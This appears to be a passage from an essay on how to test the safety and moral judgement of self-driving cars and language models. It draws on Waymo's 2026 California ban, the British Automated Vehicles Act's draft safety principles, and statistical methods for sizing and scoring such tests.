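Driverless cars also show a gap between verdict and behaviour. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its motorways after several incidents, including three cars driving into a construction zone on 5 November. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* adds that Waymo had recalled 3,900 cars in June over a software problem that could lead them into closed construction zones. As in the pedestrian case, the verdict is obvious, since a car should stay out of a closed work site, but the car has to recognise the situation from cones, signs and temporary markings.

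Waymo's average safety record is nevertheless good. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, cites the company's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers, and Waymo also claims 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. An average over that many miles can be excellent even if the cars drive badly in one uncommon kind of place.

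Julian De Freitas and colleagues proposed in 2021 that commonsense driving tests should replace dilemmas for examining self-driving cars. A licensing authority can test a human on a few roads and presume that the person will cope sensibly with a burst water main or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. It can't presume this of a self-driving car, so somebody has to test the car on such situations. People agree at once about how to handle a burst water main, whereas a brake-failure dilemma often divides people even though it takes only two lines to describe. The difficulty in the commonsense tests is getting a machine to notice what matters.

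Authorities in two countries are already doing work of this kind. According to the Department for Transport, Britain's driving-test and vehicle certification agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar assessment for lane-keeping systems. It would define a careful and competent driver as one who would qualify to train as a driving examiner.

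Veljko Dubljević, Dario Cecchini and colleagues use low-stakes traffic scenarios for a different purpose, which is to find out what people's judgements depend on. Their scenarios vary the agent's character, the deed and the consequence. With two versions of each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios, and comparing the ratings shows how much each element matters. Here are invented ratings, from 0 to 10, for half of such a set, with the driver's character held constant:

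| Deed | Nobody is hurt | Somebody is bruised |
|---|---|---|
| Driver stops at the crossing | 9 | 7 |
| Driver fails to stop | 4 | 0 |

Failing to stop lowers the rating by five points if nobody is hurt and seven if somebody is. The bruise lowers it by two points after a proper stop and four after a failure to stop. The two elements therefore interact, and a principle that adds a fixed penalty for each would get at least one of the four ratings wrong. A builder who tested only crashes would miss the cases in the left-hand column, which make up most driving.

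Character is harder to apply to a machine. A considerate driver and an inconsiderate one may do the same thing for different reasons, but it isn't obvious what would make a car inconsiderate. The builder could drop character from the model or replace it with the planner's objective, such as saving time.

On a real road, the pedestrian case includes several ways to brake, which the minimal scenario treats as a single option. In July and August 2026, researchers from Chemnitz and Berlin had pedestrians encounter an automated shuttle that braked in different ways and stopped at different distances. idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026) reports preliminary results in which both the braking and the stopping position substantially affected how people experienced the encounter. In a second study, it made no significant difference whether the shuttle seemed to be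 automated, driven by a person on board or controlled remotely. On a campus road, a gentle early stop and a hard stop just short of a pedestrian are different ways to treat that person, even though neither injures anyone.

### Simulation and crash records

Most dangerous cases can't be staged safely, so builders test them in simulation. Some cases come from records of past crashes. The builder reconstructs the road, the speeds and the positions a few seconds before impact, replaces one of the drivers with the model, and runs the simulation from there. This tests the model on situations that really happened, with parked vans, poor light and people who behaved foolishly.

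If the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, the simulation penalises sensible actions such as slowing down, as happened with the Munich planner. The result also depends on when the scene begins. Starting two seconds before impact tests the emergency manoeuvre, while starting twenty seconds before tests whether the car would already have been going more slowly. Running both shows whether the model avoids emergencies or only handles them well.

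Crash records also contain only the situations in which human drivers failed. A test set built from them will include many cases of tired or drunk driving and few errors peculiar to machines, such as following the wrong lane markings into roadworks. The Department for Transport warns that British statistics may not represent the full range of collisions, and that some police forces have had problems collecting the data. It would be sensible to add near misses from the car's own test drives, including every occasion when a safety driver took over.

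A builder should also run some of the simulated cases on a test track. Only the track test starts from what the sensors record, so only it could reveal that the car labels a pedestrian as an object. If the car brakes for a dummy in simulation but not on the track, the fault probably lies in the sensors or in the simulation of them.

### What British law requires

Great Britain is writing an acceptance standard for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, a vehicle passes the *self-driving test* if its designers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. Ministers must pay particular regard to a statement of safety principles when judging this. They must also assess the performance of authorised vehicles every year, including how consistent it is with the statement.

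The Department for Transport published a draft of the standard in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The standard is not yet in force. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, published in October by the trade association techUK, says the department will now analyse the responses and Parliament must approve the final version. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* gives 2027 as the government's target for putting the whole framework into operation.

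The draft sets the standard at the level of "careful and competent human drivers". This is higher than the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted, careless or drunk. Its ten principles describe behaviour:

1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code.
2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards.
4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
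5. Behave predictably.
6. Improve road safety for all.
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services.
9. Operate autonomously only within the limits of the design.
10. Take account of the territory where the vehicle will operate.

Because the draft doesn't rank its principles, it gives someone building a moral model something closer to a list of features than a principle. If a cyclist falls in front of the car and the only free space is across a solid line, the first principle counts against crossing the line and the sixth counts in favour. techUK wants the principles applied flexibly and in context, which seems unavoidable, but the builder still has to decide how to rank them.

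Under the sixth principle, which has the most moral content, the vehicle should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and to others, without "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A builder can't check this from total harm alone. In Geisslinger's simulations, the planner that aimed only at equality caused less total harm than the planner with no risk term, but a fifth more harm to the car's own occupants. The draft leaves open whether that increase is disproportionate.

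In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne criticise the wording. They argue that vehicles should have to take active steps to minimise risk, not merely seek to do so. They also think the seventh principle's phrase "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the standard of a careful and competent driver.

Under the draft's tenth principle, any human driving data that a developer uses to show that a vehicle travels safely should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey the traffic rules. That would exclude a model that learned to speed by copying most drivers. The draft has no principle on explainability because the department thinks it fits better in other parts of the framework. A vehicle could therefore satisfy all ten principles without providing any explanation of its actions.

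Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport declined, partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one. If human drivers caused a certain kind of death once in 100 million miles, for example, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without causing one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo's 56.7 million miles are less than a fifth of that. Behaviour is easier to test before a vehicle goes on sale, but a car can drive well in every test and still fail in a situation the tests didn't include.

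### Testing language models

A language model can take part in moral decisions by extracting features for an explicit principle or by giving verdicts itself. Published test sets for the second role range from simple to realistic cases. MultiTP consists of trolley-style dilemmas, DailyDilemmas covers everyday conflicts, and MoReBench uses longer, more realistic cases and scores the model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. A model that does well on one set may not do well on a more realistic one, just as ratings of trolley problems only weakly predicted what people did in Ghent. Scores also no longer apply once a developer replaces the model, so a builder has to test the exact version the product will use.

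A language model's verdict on a scenario can change with the wording, a problem that a decision table doesn't have. Suppose two models each face 100 cases in ten different wordings, and each gives the right verdict 90% of the time. The first gets 90 cases right in all ten wordings and ten cases wrong in all ten. The second gets every case right in nine wordings and wrong in one. The first model's errors are confined to ten cases, which somebody can study and perhaps trace to a missing feature. The second model can fail on any case, depending on the wording. A builder should therefore report average accuracy together with the number of cases a model gets right in every wording, which is 90 for the first model and none for the second.

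Adding detail to a case takes more care than rewording it, because some details can legitimately change the verdict. Rain lengthens the stopping distance, and a dark coat at night makes a pedestrian harder to see. When the coat's colour doesn't affect visibility, it should not change the verdict, and if it does, the model has a fault. The builder should decide which details are irrelevant before running the test, preferably with someone else checking the list. Otherwise, every unwelcome change of verdict will start to look justified.

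To find out whether a model acts on its verdicts, the builder can give it each case twice, once as a question and once in a simulator where its output controls the car. Here are invented results for 300 cases in which braking is right:

| | Car brakes | Car continues |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "brake" | 280 | 12 |
| Model answers "continue" | 8 | 0 |

The model answers "brake" in 292 cases and the car brakes in 288, but the answer and the action differ in 20 cases. In 12 of these, the model correctly answers "brake" but the car drives on, and a written test would have counted them as successes. The builder therefore has to compare answers and actions case by case rather than rely on the totals, and should check whether the text and the simulator supplied the same information before blaming the model.

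### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that it makes no serious error in *n* of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small.

If a model makes no serious errors in 300 cases, the upper limit on its rate of serious errors is about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it must get through about 3,000 cases without a serious error. A single serious error raises the limit by more than half.

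| Serious errors found | Upper limit with 300 cases | Upper limit with 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |

Even an error rate of 0.1% may be far too high. If 3,900 cars, the number in Waymo's recall, each met ten such situations a day, that rate would mean 39 serious errors every day. Testing before release can rule out a bad model, but showing that a model is very good requires monitoring it on the road. This is a practical argument for the annual assessment in the British act.

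The independence of the test cases matters as much as their number. Thirty situations, each worded ten ways, make 300 test items, but if a model that fails on one wording of a situation tends to fail on all of them, the items provide little more information than 30 would. The upper limit on the failure rate is then closer to 10% than 1%.

### A test plan

The cases should come from the setting where the machine will work. For a car, this means recorded drives on the roads it will use, at all hours and in all seasons. A purely random sample will contain too few unusual situations. Suppose roadworks make up 1% of situations, and a model fails in one roadworks situation out of five but never elsewhere. Its overall error rate is 0.2%, and it has a 55% chance of handling 300 random cases without a mistake. In a separate test of 300 roadworks situations, the model would fail about 60 times. The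 builder should sample each kind of situation separately, then weight the results by how often each kind occurs to get the overall error rate.

Some cases must stay hidden from the people who build the model. Once they have seen a failure and corrected it, that case belongs in the regression suite, and passing it is no longer evidence of how the model handles new situations. After a recall over construction zones, for example, engineers should test the model on construction zones they have never examined. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A model with an error rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing 300 cases without an error. But if a team tries 20 such models, each on a fresh set of 300, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. The report on the model that passes should state how many others failed.

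For each important case, the builder should make versions that differ in one feature. If the case has a pedestrian ahead, one version might replace her with a cardboard figure, and another might put her behind a barrier. With ten yes-or-no features, changing one at a time takes ten extra cases, compared with 1,023 for every combination. Changing only one feature misses faults that appear only when two change together, such as a wet road and a worn tyre. Testing every pair as well takes another 45 cases, which is still manageable.

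Several people should judge each case independently, and the record should keep all their verdicts, not only the majority's. Suppose the judges are unanimous on 200 cases and split six to four on another 100. A model that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen judge about 87% of the time, which is the best any model can do. On the unanimous cases alone, the same score would mean 26 clear mistakes. It makes sense to count a serious error only where the judges agree that the model's verdict is unacceptable, and to examine the split cases separately, because the judges may have imagined different facts.

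A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, so its reasons should be scored separately. Before the judges see the model's explanation, they can list the features that ought to matter. The builder can then note which of these the explanation cites and which irrelevant ones it adds. A fluent explanation may still be unrelated to how the model reached its verdict, and the builder can check this with the single-feature versions. If the model gives the person in the road as its reason for braking but still brakes when the road is empty, it must have been responding to something else.

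Finally, the model should be able to abstain when it cannot determine what to do, and the scoring has to make abstaining worthwhile. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Many tests have no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining.

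Abstaining can also hide weakness. If a model abstains on 100 of 300 cases and makes no serious error on the rest, the upper limit on its serious error rate is 1.5%, compared with 1% if it had decided all 300 without one. That limit covers only the kinds of case it decided, so the builder should report how often it abstains in each kind of situation. A moving car keeps moving when its model abstains, so abstaining means choosing some default, such as slowing down in its own lane. The builder should judge that default on the same cases as every other option.
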